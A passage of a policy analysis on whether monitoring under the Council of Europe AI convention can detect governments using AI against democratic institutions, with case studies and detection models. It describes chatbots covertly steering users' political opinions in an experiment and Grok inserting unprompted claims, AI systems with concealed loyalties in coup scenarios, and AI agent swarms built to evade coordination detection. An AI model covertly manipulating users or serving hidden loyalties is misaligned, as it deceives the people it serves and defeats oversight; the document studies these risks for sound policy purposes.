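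The European Parliament's committee of inquiry into spyware, which worked from 2022 to 2023, relied heavily on what laboratories and journalists had already found. It could invite ministers but could not compel them to appear, and the Polish government refused to meet its delegation. In October 2023, almost two years after the first Polish victims became known, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked several governments to explain their use of spyware.

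### Romania's annulled presidential election

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who had been given little chance in the polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Ten days later the president declassified intelligence documents about Georgescu's campaign on TikTok. They described some 25,000 accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, and one user who had paid influencers about $381,000. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December.

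The intelligence services produced evidence quickly because they could combine their own monitoring with information from the platform, but outsiders could check little of that evidence. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

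The role of AI is also disputed. Paid influencers, recycled accounts and coordinated comments do not require AI. TikTok's recommendation system, which is AI under the treaty's definition, spread the videos, but it is unclear how much Georgescu's supporters manipulated it and how much they benefited from the way it normally works.

On 13 December, the president of the Parliamentary Assembly asked the Venice Commission for an opinion, which it published on 27 January 2025 (Council of Europe, *Venice Commission urgent report on the cancellation of election results*, 2025). The commission did not examine the facts of the Romanian case because the question was general (Council of Europe, *Conditions and legal standards*, 2025). According to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*, it advised that authorities should annul an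 election only in exceptional circumstances, when irregularities have damaged its integrity beyond repair and annulment would do less harm than accepting the result.

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) also warned courts against relying solely on classified intelligence, because the public cannot verify it. The agencies best placed to find a covert AI campaign work for the government, which could use a secret finding as a pretext for cancelling an election it had lost.

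The European Court of Human Rights refused Georgescu's request for an injunction against the annulment, according to Table.Media's *Council of Europe cautiously criticizes annulment of election in Romania* (2025).

### Face recognition and banned marches in Hungary

In 2025 Hungary openly passed a law that let the police use AI against demonstrators. According to EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, parliament adopted the law within 24 hours and without public debate, and it took effect on 15 April. The law effectively banned LGBTQ+ demonstrations and made taking part in a banned demonstration a petty offence. It also extended face recognition to all petty offences, so the police could use it to identify and fine demonstrators. Face recognition counts as AI because it infers a person's identity from an image.

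ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records how the police applied the ban. On 20 June 2025 the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, upheld a police ban on one planned march. That day the organisers announced a new march on the same route to protest against the ban. The police banned that march the next day and accused the organisers of "repackaging" its purpose.

Budapest Pride took place on 28 June as a city government event and drew more than 100,000 people. The police later announced that they would not fine participants, so outsiders could not use fines to infer whether the police had run anyone's face through the system. Although the law was public from the start, it is still not known whether the police used it on the crowd.

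EDRi argues in *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* that the system amounts to real-time remote biometric identification, which the EU's AI Act largely forbids the police to use in public places, and urges the European Commission to act. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) and other groups sent evidence to a UN special rapporteur that November. Such organisations were under pressure themselves, as a Hungarian bill of 2025 would have let the government blacklist civil society groups and media outlets and block their funding (Amnesty International, *The State of the World's Human Rights*).

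### The software that assigns Polish judges

Since January 2018 a program run by Poland's justice ministry, known by its Polish initials SLPS, has assigned court cases to judges at random. The government presented random assignment as protection against favouritism, but the minister in charge of the program was also the chief prosecutor, and nobody outside the ministry could see how it worked.

Watchdog Polska, a transparency group, asked for the source code, and the ministry refused. A Warsaw court upheld the refusal in December 2018. The judges considered the code merely technical information and thought auditors, rather than the public, should oversee such tools (Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*).

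The Moje Państwo Foundation won access to the algorithm, a step-by-step description of the procedure, after four years of litigation. The ministry published 46 pages. The foundation's engineer could follow the method but warned that a description could not prove that the ministry's computer ran the same program. He pointed out that an operator might repeat a draw until the desired judge came up, and asked who controlled a setting that excluded judges from the draw. He thought the public could fully trust the system only if the ministry also published the input data and used an outside source of randomness, such as lottery results (Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021)).

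Polish media had reported that the system sometimes gave several politically sensitive trials of the same person to the same judge. Such reports are hard to interpret on their own. If a court division has 20 judges, the chance that three particular cases all go to the same judge is 1 in 400, so among 2,000 sets of three cases, about five would turn out that way by luck. Only a full record of the draws could reveal a pattern, and the foundation had to go to court again to ask for that record.

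In October 2025 a new justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, alleged, citing IT specialists, that one person in the ministry could determine which judge received a case (300polityka's *Żurek* (2025)). His deputy, Mazur (2025), told parliament the next month that the system had made serious errors in its first year, which significantly affected the assignment of cases. He also listed nine later faults that he described as not critical. The ministry had ordered a security audit that included the source code, almost eight years after the program went into use. The ministry has admitted errors, but nobody has publicly proved that anyone rigged a draw.

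In October 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case referred by a Warsaw court. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), the court accepted that a panel assigned by the system could be an independent tribunal, but required transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. By then the ministry had reduced the system's role, and in cases with three judges, only the lead judge must now be drawn at random (Polish Ministry of Justice).

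Some coverage, including CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question*, describes the program used to assign judges as AI. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* points out that a random number generator is not obviously an AI system, which seems right. A government could therefore interfere with the assignment of judges through software that the AI convention does not cover.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

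Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded that many repay everything they had received. From 2013 it used a self-learning model that scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score.

Although the model was AI, much of the harm had other causes. The authority interpreted the law so strictly that a family could lose its whole allowance over a missing signature, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents for using the same childminding agency.

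The Dutch childcare benefits scandal came to light through a lawyer's cases and requests for documents, not through study of the model. In 2014 the lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that the tax authority was treating many clients of one agency in the same way. The national ombudsman criticised that case in 2017. Journalists and two members of parliament kept asking for documents, but the ministry withheld some, including a warning from one of its own lawyers that the authority was acting unlawfully. In July 2020, about seven years after the model went into use, the data protection authority, which could demand access to the files, established that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

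The scandal affected access to justice and parliament's oversight of ministers, although the Dutch government was not trying to weaken democracy. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That October, at the Dutch parliament's request, the Venice Commission gave an opinion on the legal protection of citizens.

### What AI companies have disclosed

The companies that run chatbots can read what their users ask for, and since 2024 some have published reports on misuse. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operator that had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts. The operator used Claude to write comments and to decide when each account should like, share or reply. It served clients with interests in several countries. Anthropic thought the pattern resembled state-backed campaigns but could not confirm a link to any government.

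Two of OpenAI's disclosures are closer to the conduct that the AI convention addresses. In June 2025 the company reported that a marketing firm in the Philippines had used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments praising the country's president and attacking the vice-president. OpenAI did not establish who had paid for them. In February 2026 it described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT the previous October to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The model's safeguards blocked the request. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

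The last case shows that discovery can depend heavily on a user's carelessness. In another case, OpenAI found a group building a tool to monitor protests abroad for the Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run on a freely available model that OpenAI could not observe, and the company learned of it only because the group also used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales pitches. If a ministry used only an open model on its own computers, no AI company would have a record of it.

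Companies also decide what to publish. Their reports usually describe accounts and methods in some detail, but outsiders cannot examine the underlying conversations. A company might hesitate to accuse a government that is a large customer, although there is no evidence that this has happened.

### How much covert persuasion changes opinions

Most of the operations in these reports attracted little attention online, but a chatbot can also influence people who already use and trust it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed almost at once, but they might have missed the effects of a subtler instruction to the chatbot.

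Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change users' political opinions. They built a chatbot and paid American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

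Covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. For a proposal of 1,500 dollars a month, covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the one-point estimate ranges from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on such a vote could be zero.

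One reason for the small effect is that 40 percent of the covert group never encountered the argument, even though Velez and colleagues added features that steered users towards economic subjects. That explains only part of it. Being in the covert group raised the chance of meeting the argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who actually met it was roughly

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

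about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. The median covert conversation contained 54 words about the basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect covert steering by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in the answers. This would work for a public chatbot, but detection would be much harder if a government steered only selected users, since an auditor's test account might never receive the altered answers.

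Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI changed opinions on British policy more than ordinary people, professional canvassers or champion debaters did, even when the debaters had prepared and stood to win cash prizes. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as the canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its advantage over the best-trained debaters disappeared. They think the AI was persuasive because of the number of factual claims it made. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell the difference.

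The two results are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of persuasive conversations once they begin, while Velez and colleagues measured how rarely they begin in ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that conversations like theirs, with a median length of 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce outside a paid study. Among people they surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

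A small effect could still decide a close election. If 2 million people used a biased chatbot and the one-point estimate held, about 20,000 votes would change. No monitor could find a shift of that size in the election results, because the effects of ordinary campaigning and polling errors are larger. Evidence of covert persuasion would have to come from the chatbot's answers or instructions, or from someone who had seen them. Neither experiment tested a chatbot that people must use, for instance to claim a government benefit.

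### AI and the concentration of power

AI could also help office-holders by means other than persuasion. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson discusses in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. *AI-Enabled Coups* starts from the observation that anyone who seizes power illegally needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do the work of those people, a leader would no longer need their consent.

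Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems openly built to obey one leader, systems with loyalties that their developers have concealed, and a small group having sole access to the most capable models. They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to powerful systems.

Most of the cases above came to light partly because people had taken part in them. Poland's parliamentary committee could question 77 witnesses, and a lawyer inside the Dutch ministry had written a warning. If software replaced the officers who select targets and the clerks who process files, fewer people could refuse, leak or testify, and such cases would be harder to detect.

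Some proposals for preventing coups might themselves concentrate power. A commenter in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* raised, without endorsing it, the possibility that a government could cite the danger to justify installing its own allies as supervisors of AI laboratories. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made a related objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that restricting powerful models to a few trusted hands would create the concentration of power that people fear, and they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, which would leave time to respond.

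The essay *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that the danger is closer, because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking, reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a state's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. That argument rests on abilities that models already have. The essay's larger claim, that AI could replace most of the people a ruler depends on, is still a forecast. None of the governments in the cases above came close to replacing them, and most used quite ordinary software.

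### The cases compared

The table measures the time to exposure from the first known use to the first publication of solid evidence.

| Case | Institution affected | Who exposed it, and with what access | Time to exposure | Part played by treaty bodies | AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus in Poland | Opposition, prosecutors | Citizen Lab and the Associated Press, from victims' phones; the next government revealed the scale | About 4 years | None in the exposure | No |
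| Pegasus in Hungary | Media | Journalists and Amnesty, from a leaked list and victims' phones | About 2 years | European Court of Human Rights had criticised the surveillance law in 2016 | No |
| Predator in Greece | Media, opposition | Citizen Lab and the European Parliament's service, from victims' phones | 9 to 10 months | None in the exposure | No; operator disputed |
| Phone spyware in Serbia | Media | Amnesty, from a victim's phone | 10 months | None | No |
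| Romania's 2024 election | Elections | Intelligence services, from their own monitoring and platform data | Weeks | Venice Commission set out general standards afterwards | Disputed |
| Face recognition in Hungary | Freedom of assembly | The law was public; its use on marchers is unknown | None for the law | None; NGOs wrote to a UN rapporteur | Yes |
| Assignment of judges in Poland | Courts | NGO, through litigation; later the ministry itself | Almost 4 years for the algorithm | None; the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2026 | No; rigging unproven |
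| Dutch childcare benefits | Access to justice, parliamentary oversight | Lawyer, journalists and members of parliament; then a regulator with access to files | About 7 years for the model | Venice Commission gave an opinion afterwards | Yes, in part |
| Comments on Philippine politics | Public debate | OpenAI, from users' accounts | Months | None | Yes; client unknown |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Public debate in Japan | OpenAI, from a user's account | About 4 months | None | Yes, at least in planning and reporting |

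## Whether each design would detect AI used against democratic institutions

Treaty bodies exposed none of the cases in the table above, but nobody had asked most of them to look for software. A fairer test is to ask what each monitoring design would find under the AI convention. The five scenarios below are set in a country that has ratified the convention.

- A law hands court functions to AI. Parliament openly passes an act under which software decides whether suspects stay in custody before trial, and judges may overrule it only with the justice ministry's approval.
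- The interior ministry secretly monitors the opposition. Its software combines phone records, camera images and online posts to predict what opposition politicians are planning.
- The ruling party sends covert messages. It pays a marketing firm to run thousands of accounts that pose as ordinary citizens, and AI writes their comments.
- An agency makes biased automated decisions. A model picks names to strike off the voter roll, or benefits to stop, and its mistakes fall mostly on districts that support the opposition.
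- A private platform tilts political content. The owner changes the recommendation system so that users see more posts that favour one side.

### Which scenarios the treaty covers

The drafters were aware of most of these dangers. In the explanatory report, the Council of Europe mentions disinformation, arbitrary surveillance and AI that influences court rulings as threats to democracy. It also lists welfare benefits and "algorithmic content selection" among the uses of AI whose effects governments should consider.

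The treaty still does not cover all five scenarios equally. The court law and the biased decisions concern public authorities, so the treaty covers them if the software counts as AI. It does not cover the surveillance if the ministry can present it as protecting national security. A ruling party is not a public authority, so its messages probably count as private conduct unless a ministry pays for them. The platform is private too. For the party and the platform, the breach would be the government's failure to address the risk, and how much the treaty requires depends on what the government declared about private actors.

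The EU has narrowed the discussion of surveillance further. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU becomes a party but its member states do not, and the European Commission represents it in the Conference of the Parties. The decision asks the Commission not to discuss or take any position on AI activities that protect national security. If another party asked about secret surveillance of the opposition in an EU country, and that country's government cited national security, the Commission would be expected not to answer.

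### The verdicts

The table assesses each design in the strongest form described in the earlier sections. In that form, expert reviewers visit the country, other governments review it as GRECO does, and anyone may submit a shadow report or a complaint. Independent measurement includes phone forensics, audits and research on platforms. The verdicts assume that journalists and campaigners can still work freely. The first row concerns a published law, which doesn't need to be detected, so it shows whether each design would identify the law as a breach.

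| Scenario | Self-reporting | Expert review | Peer review | Shadow reports | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law hands court functions to AI | Unlikely: the government would list the law but call it a reform | Likely: experts can compare the text with standards on judicial independence | Likely: officials can make the same comparison | Likely: judges and lawyers would object at once | Possible: only after the law takes effect, if researchers obtain the decisions |
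| Secret surveillance of the opposition | No: the government would have to accuse itself | Unlikely: experts cannot search the ministry's computers | Unlikely: reviewers cannot investigate individual cases | Possible: if an insider leaks | Unlikely: the data stay inside the ministry |
| Covert messages by the ruling party | No: the party would not tell the officials, or they would not report it | Unlikely: a visit does not reveal who runs an account | Unlikely: for the same reason | Possible: groups may notice the messages but rarely learn who paid | Possible: if an AI company or a platform sees the accounts |
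| Biased decisions on benefits or voter rolls | Unlikely: the agency may never have tested for bias | Possible: if the experts obtain error rates | Unlikely: a short visit leaves little time for data | Likely: people complain, and lawyers notice similar cases | Likely: if auditors can draw a sample |
| Platform tilts political content | Unlikely: the government may not know, or may benefit | Possible: experts can use published research | Unlikely: officials have no access to the platform | Possible: users may suspect a tilt but cannot prove it | Likely: experiments can measure it |

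No design works well in every scenario. Expert and peer review are strongest when the evidence is a legal text, while shadow reports and measurement are more useful when some of the evidence comes from people or data outside the government.

The surveillance in this scenario would be harder to detect than the spyware cases in the previous section. Spyware has to enter a victim's phone, where it can leave evidence, but software that analyses records the state already holds leaves evidence only on the state's own computers. Examining an opposition politician's phone would therefore not reveal this surveillance.

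### What companies can see of covert messages

When operators spread covert messages, the companies whose tools they use often hold the best evidence. In one Chinese operation, accounts posted short comments on X while long articles critical of the United States appeared on Latin American news sites. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that without seeing how the operators used AI "we would not have been able to make the connection", according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

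An outside observer might not notice such a campaign. The Philippine comments described earlier were typically no more than ten words long, and according to OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025), most of the comments OpenAI found online received no replies, likes or shares. A campaign that fails to reach people also gives local groups little reason to write a shadow report.

Contractors also make it harder to trace messages to a government. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and probably belonged to staff of a private Chinese technology firm working for provincial governments. A monitor who identified the firm would still have to show who had hired it.

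AI may also weaken the usual methods for finding coordinated accounts, which look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, for example by posting the same text at the same time. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of "swarms" of AI agents that keep separate identities, vary their wording and posting times, and adapt to the replies they receive. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was still no clear evidence in October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect teams that combine people and AI to come first, which would make detection a little easier because the people involved could reveal the operation.

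### Why one victim cannot see a bias

A person wrongly removed from a voter roll knows only about their own case, so detecting bias requires comparing many removals. Suppose that 3 percent of removals are wrong in districts that support the government and 9 percent in districts that support the opposition. An auditor who checks 500 removals from each group of districts would expect to find 15 mistakes in the first and 45 in the second. The gap of 30 is about four times its standard error of 7.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

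A campaign group that receives 20 complaints from opposition districts cannot show that wrongful removals from the voter roll were concentrated there, because it does not know how many removals were correct or how many people elsewhere were removed without complaining. An auditor can still use the group's report to decide where to look. Detection in this scenario therefore depends more on whether somebody can demand the records than on whether evidence exists.

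### Measuring a platform from outside

Researchers have already measured, without the company's help, how a platform's algorithm treats political content. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to keep either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. X offered both, so the researchers only had to assign people to one at random. Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they saw in each feed.

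The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of questions about policy and current events, but their party loyalties did not change.

The experiment also shows how a monitor could miss a real effect. Users who already had the algorithmic feed did not change their views when they switched it off, probably because they kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which academics carried out with Meta, found no political effect, but it tested only what happened when users switched the algorithm off. A monitor that used only that kind of test would have wrongly concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect.

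A measured tilt doesn't prove that the owner intended it. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that the platform's algorithm favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought the company. The fieldwork ended in September 2023, but the paper didn't come out until February 2026, more than a year after a presidential election.

Most platforms do not offer such a convenient comparison, so researchers need the company's data. Failures to give researchers access accounted for a third of the fine that X received in December 2025, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). X had, among other things, interpreted too narrowly who qualified for access. The Commission accepted X's plan to correct this seven months later (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*,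 2026). In December 2023, the Commission had begun a separate investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommendation system, which it widened in January 2026 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Conference of the Parties has no powers comparable to the Commission's.

### Detection as a product

Four things must all happen before a treaty body learns of a hidden breach, so the chance of detection is a product:

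*P* = *s* × *t* × *a* × *r*.

Here *s* is the probability that the act falls within the treaty's scope, *t* is the probability that it leaves a trace, *a* is the probability that someone with access to the trace looks at it, and *r* is the probability that this person can report what they found. Each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions being met.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that a ministry secretly uses AI against the opposition, and that the act has a 60 percent chance of falling within scope and a 50 percent chance of leaving a trace. Someone with access looks in 40 percent of such cases and can report in half of those. Then

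0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06.

Shadow reports could raise the last two factors, because more people would be looking and would have somewhere to send their evidence. If *a* rises to 0.7 and *r* to 0.8, the result is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

Detection becomes almost three times as likely, but the government would still go undetected five times out of six. Even if somebody always looked and could always report, the probability of detection could not exceed 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, because some uses leave no trace and some are exempt from the treaty.

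The weakest factor differs between the scenarios. For secret surveillance, it is scope or trace. Covert messages leave many traces, but usually with companies that decide what to publish. Biased decisions leave records that outsiders often cannot obtain. For the court law, all four factors are high, so the difficulty is getting the government to respond.

A government that repeats a breach runs a greater risk of detection. If ten breaches each had an independent 6 percent chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 percent. Shadow reports would raise it to about 84 percent. Real breaches are not independent, though, because a ministry that classifies one surveillance programme as national security will probably classify the other nine the same way.

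### Why the channels fail together

Running several designs side by side seems to solve much of this problem. For example, if expert review, peer review and shadow reports each had a 30 percent chance of finding a breach, and worked independently, the chance that at least one found it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

But all three channels rely on the same people. Visiting experts and foreign officials learn much of what they know from local journalists, lawyers and campaigners, who also write the shadow reports. Suppose, again for illustration, that each channel works half the time in an open country but only one time in ten in a closed one. With equal numbers of open and closed countries, the average is still 30 percent, but the chance that at least one channel succeeds is 88 percent in an open country and 27 percent in a closed one. A government that uses AI against its opponents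 is more likely to run a closed country, so the 66 percent figure overstates the chance of detection where monitoring matters most.

Some forms of measurement fail when the other channels do. Incident databases need local reporters, and laboratories need victims who dare to hand over their phones. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues cite work from Ethiopia and Mali showing that pressure and difficulty reaching reliable sources can steer fact-checkers away from sensitive political claims. They also warn that election monitors who use social media to gauge public opinion may mistake fabricated support for real support.

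Civil society organisations can adapt to a few government restrictions, for instance by registering as companies or raising money from the public, and the restrictions themselves may attract attention abroad. Across 159 countries between 1998 and 2007, international criticism rose with the number of kinds of restriction a government imposed, up to about six. Beyond six it fell, because local groups could no longer gather and pass on information. A monitor that counted shadow reports could therefore mistake a decline caused by heavier restrictions for an improvement.

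Complaints can also cause the closure. PoliSciData's *When Human Rights Complaints Backfire* summarises work by Christoph Steinert and Hannah Smidt, who argue that public criticism resulting from human rights complaints increases repression of civil society. If they are right, a successful complaint can reduce *a* and *r* for the next one.

Evidence held abroad is the main exception. A government can shut down an election monitor in its capital, but it cannot easily delete the records of a foreign AI company or platform. This protection is lost if the government runs a freely available model itself.

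### How long a finding takes

Even a review that always succeeds can arrive too late. Let *C* be the length of the review cycle and *R* the time from the start of a review to its published findings. If a breach begins *x* years into the cycle, the next review starts *C* − *x* years later. Since the breach may begin at any point with equal probability, this wait averages *C*/2, and the expected delay is

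*C*/2 + *R*.

With a five-year cycle and reviews that take eighteen months, the expected delay is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 years, a full term of office in many countries. The delay can range from eighteen months to six and a half years. The national minorities reviews listed earlier suggest that eighteen months is a realistic value for *R*. If the gap between reviews grew to 14 years, as the UN committees now risk, the expected delay would be eight and a half years.

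Voters would rarely get the finding in time. Suppose that the breach begins at a random moment in a four-year term. A finding can precede the next election only if the breach began in the first two and a half years, and then only if a review happened to start soon enough. The probability is

2.5² ÷ (2 × 4 × 5) ≈ 0.16.

This still assumes that the review finds the breach. If each review has a probability *q* of doing so, the expected number of failed reviews before detection is (1 − *q*)/*q*, and each one adds another cycle to the delay. In the illustrative case above, an act that is in scope and leaves a lasting trace has *q* = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the expected delay grows from 4 years to 24. Shadow reports raise *q* to 0.56 and reduce the expected delay to about 8 years. A complaints procedure that is open at any time can avoid the wait for the next cycle, but only if someone already has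 a complaint to make.

### Whether monitoring matters when it uncovers nothing

Defenders of soft monitoring can object that detection is the wrong test. A review may deter officials, teach them something or start a domestic debate without exposing a secret. Simmons and Creamer's results on reporting under the torture convention support this view.

Deterrence depends on the same probabilities, however. An official who weighs the risks will refrain only if the probability of detection times the loss from exposure is greater than the gain. At a 6 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be about 17 times the gain, and at 17 percent about six times. Officials do not know these probabilities and may overestimate them, which would strengthen deterrence. But the convention itself adds little to the loss from exposure, and an official worried about detection can lower the risk by classifying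 the system as a security matter instead of switching it off.

Learning is more promising for unintended breaches. If a government has to report how often its benefits model errs in each district, the agency must measure the error rates, and it may correct the bias before any reviewer arrives. Domestic debate suits the court law, which everyone can read, and can work for a platform's tilt once researchers have published evidence of it, but it cannot start over surveillance that nobody knows about. The objection is therefore sound for three of the scenarios and weak for secret surveillance and covert messages.

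Reviews that find nothing can also do harm if people treat them as a clean bill of health. Suppose that there is a 30 percent chance that a government is breaking the treaty in secret and a 6 percent chance that a review would detect it. After a review that finds nothing, the probability of a breach is

(0.3 × 0.94) ÷ (0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7) ≈ 0.29.

The clean review has told outsiders almost nothing, yet the government can quote it in an election campaign.

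### False alarms and political accusations

A monitor that tries to catch more covert campaigns will also accuse more innocent people. If 10 of 100 sudden waves of online support are covert campaigns, a detector that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags one in ten of the genuine waves will flag 17 waves, 9 of them genuine. Genuine movements often look coordinated because their supporters share slogans and post at the same time.

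Governments and parties can exploit this uncertainty. Schroeder and colleagues (2025) warn that people may discredit opponents by calling them bots, and that some manipulators may even welcome exposure because it makes citizens doubt everything they read. They add that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, and that badly designed rules could let a government punish selected platforms. A ruling party might try to reject a result it dislikes by accusing the opposition of running an AI campaign, so the Venice Commission's warning about secret evidence, issued after Romania's annulled election, is relevant here too.

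Shadow reports carry a similar risk, since a group friendly to the government can use one to accuse the opposition as easily as an independent group can accuse a ministry. If a treaty body repeated one false claim, every other government would also have an excuse to dismiss its findings.

Reviewers can reduce the damage by wording their findings carefully. Whether accounts acted together, who ran them and who paid are separate findings, and a reviewer can publish one without implying the others. Similarly, a reviewer can report that an algorithm favours one side without accusing its owner. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that detectors look for inauthentic coordination and ignore whether the messages are true, so that no authority has to rule on political opinions.

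Checking takes time, though. The confidential stage of a national minorities review alone takes about three months, longer than many election campaigns.

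## Rules that the parties could still adopt

The Conference of the Parties can give more people a reason to look for evidence of secret programmes and somewhere to send it, though it cannot ensure that such programmes leave evidence. It can do much of this without amending the treaty, because it writes its own rules of procedure.

### Procedure, amendment or protocol

Articles 23 and 24 already let the Conference set the format of reports, make recommendations and hold hearings. Article 25, in the text published by the Council of Europe, also requires the parties to exchange information about AI that may significantly affect democracy, including risks in the private sector. Rules of procedure can organise these powers but cannot create new duties, so a government could ignore a rule that ordered it to open its intelligence service's files.

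New duties need an amendment, which every party must accept. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters intended amendments mainly for minor procedural and technical changes and expected major changes to take the form of amending protocols. These can be slow. The one the Council of Europe adopted for its data protection convention in 2018 had still not entered into force five years later. Article 23 also allows the Conference to consider "supplementation" of the treaty, so willing parties could propose a separate protocol that binds only the states that ratify it, as the tobacco convention's parties did for illicit trade in tobacco products.

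| Change | Basis in the treaty | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Common report template, publication, fixed reporting interval | Article 24 | Rules of procedure |
| Submissions and hearings for civil society | Article 23(2) | Rules of procedure |
| Urgent review, or review of a country that has not reported | Article 23(2) | Rules of procedure, though a party could argue that the article covers only general problems |
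| Standing expert group | Article 23(6) | A proposal by the Conference and a decision by the Committee of Ministers |
| Direct reports from national oversight bodies | Articles 23(2) and 26 | Rules can invite them, but only national law can require them |
| Country visits | None explicit | Each government's consent |
| Rulings on complaints from the public | None | Probably a protocol |
| Compulsory access to systems, sanctions, a narrower security exemption | None | An amendment or protocol |

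It is least clear whether the parties could adopt rules on complaints. The Aarhus Convention expressly requires its parties to set up a review of compliance, but the AI convention does not. The Conference could still accept information from anyone and discuss it without ruling on the case.

### Preparations so far

Until the Conference exists, a Council of Europe committee on new technologies (CDNET) looks after the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) give it eleven tasks due by the end of 2027. Seven concern HUDERIA, the risk assessment method, and none concerns the Conference's rules or a template for government reports. The lack of ratifications may explain the omission, but CDNET could still prepare drafts, which would help because the Conference will have only twelve months to adopt the rules. CDNET next meets in April 2027, according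 to the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET*.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has asked the Conference to "fully use its powers" and review how every party deals with private companies. It also wants to take part in the Conference. Global Partners Digital (2024), a civil society organisation that followed the negotiations, was "cautiously optimistic" about the final draft but regretted that it lacked red lines and clear criteria for assessing risks. None of this amounts to a set of rules, so the options below adapt procedures that other bodies already use.

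### An inventory in every report

The parties could adopt a template in which each government lists the AI systems that public bodies use in courts, elections and policing, with the purpose, agency, supplier and latest risk assessment of each. For intelligence services, the government could report who oversees their use of AI and how many systems it has withheld under the national security exemption. The number alone would reveal little to an enemy, but members of parliament could question the government if it rose suddenly.

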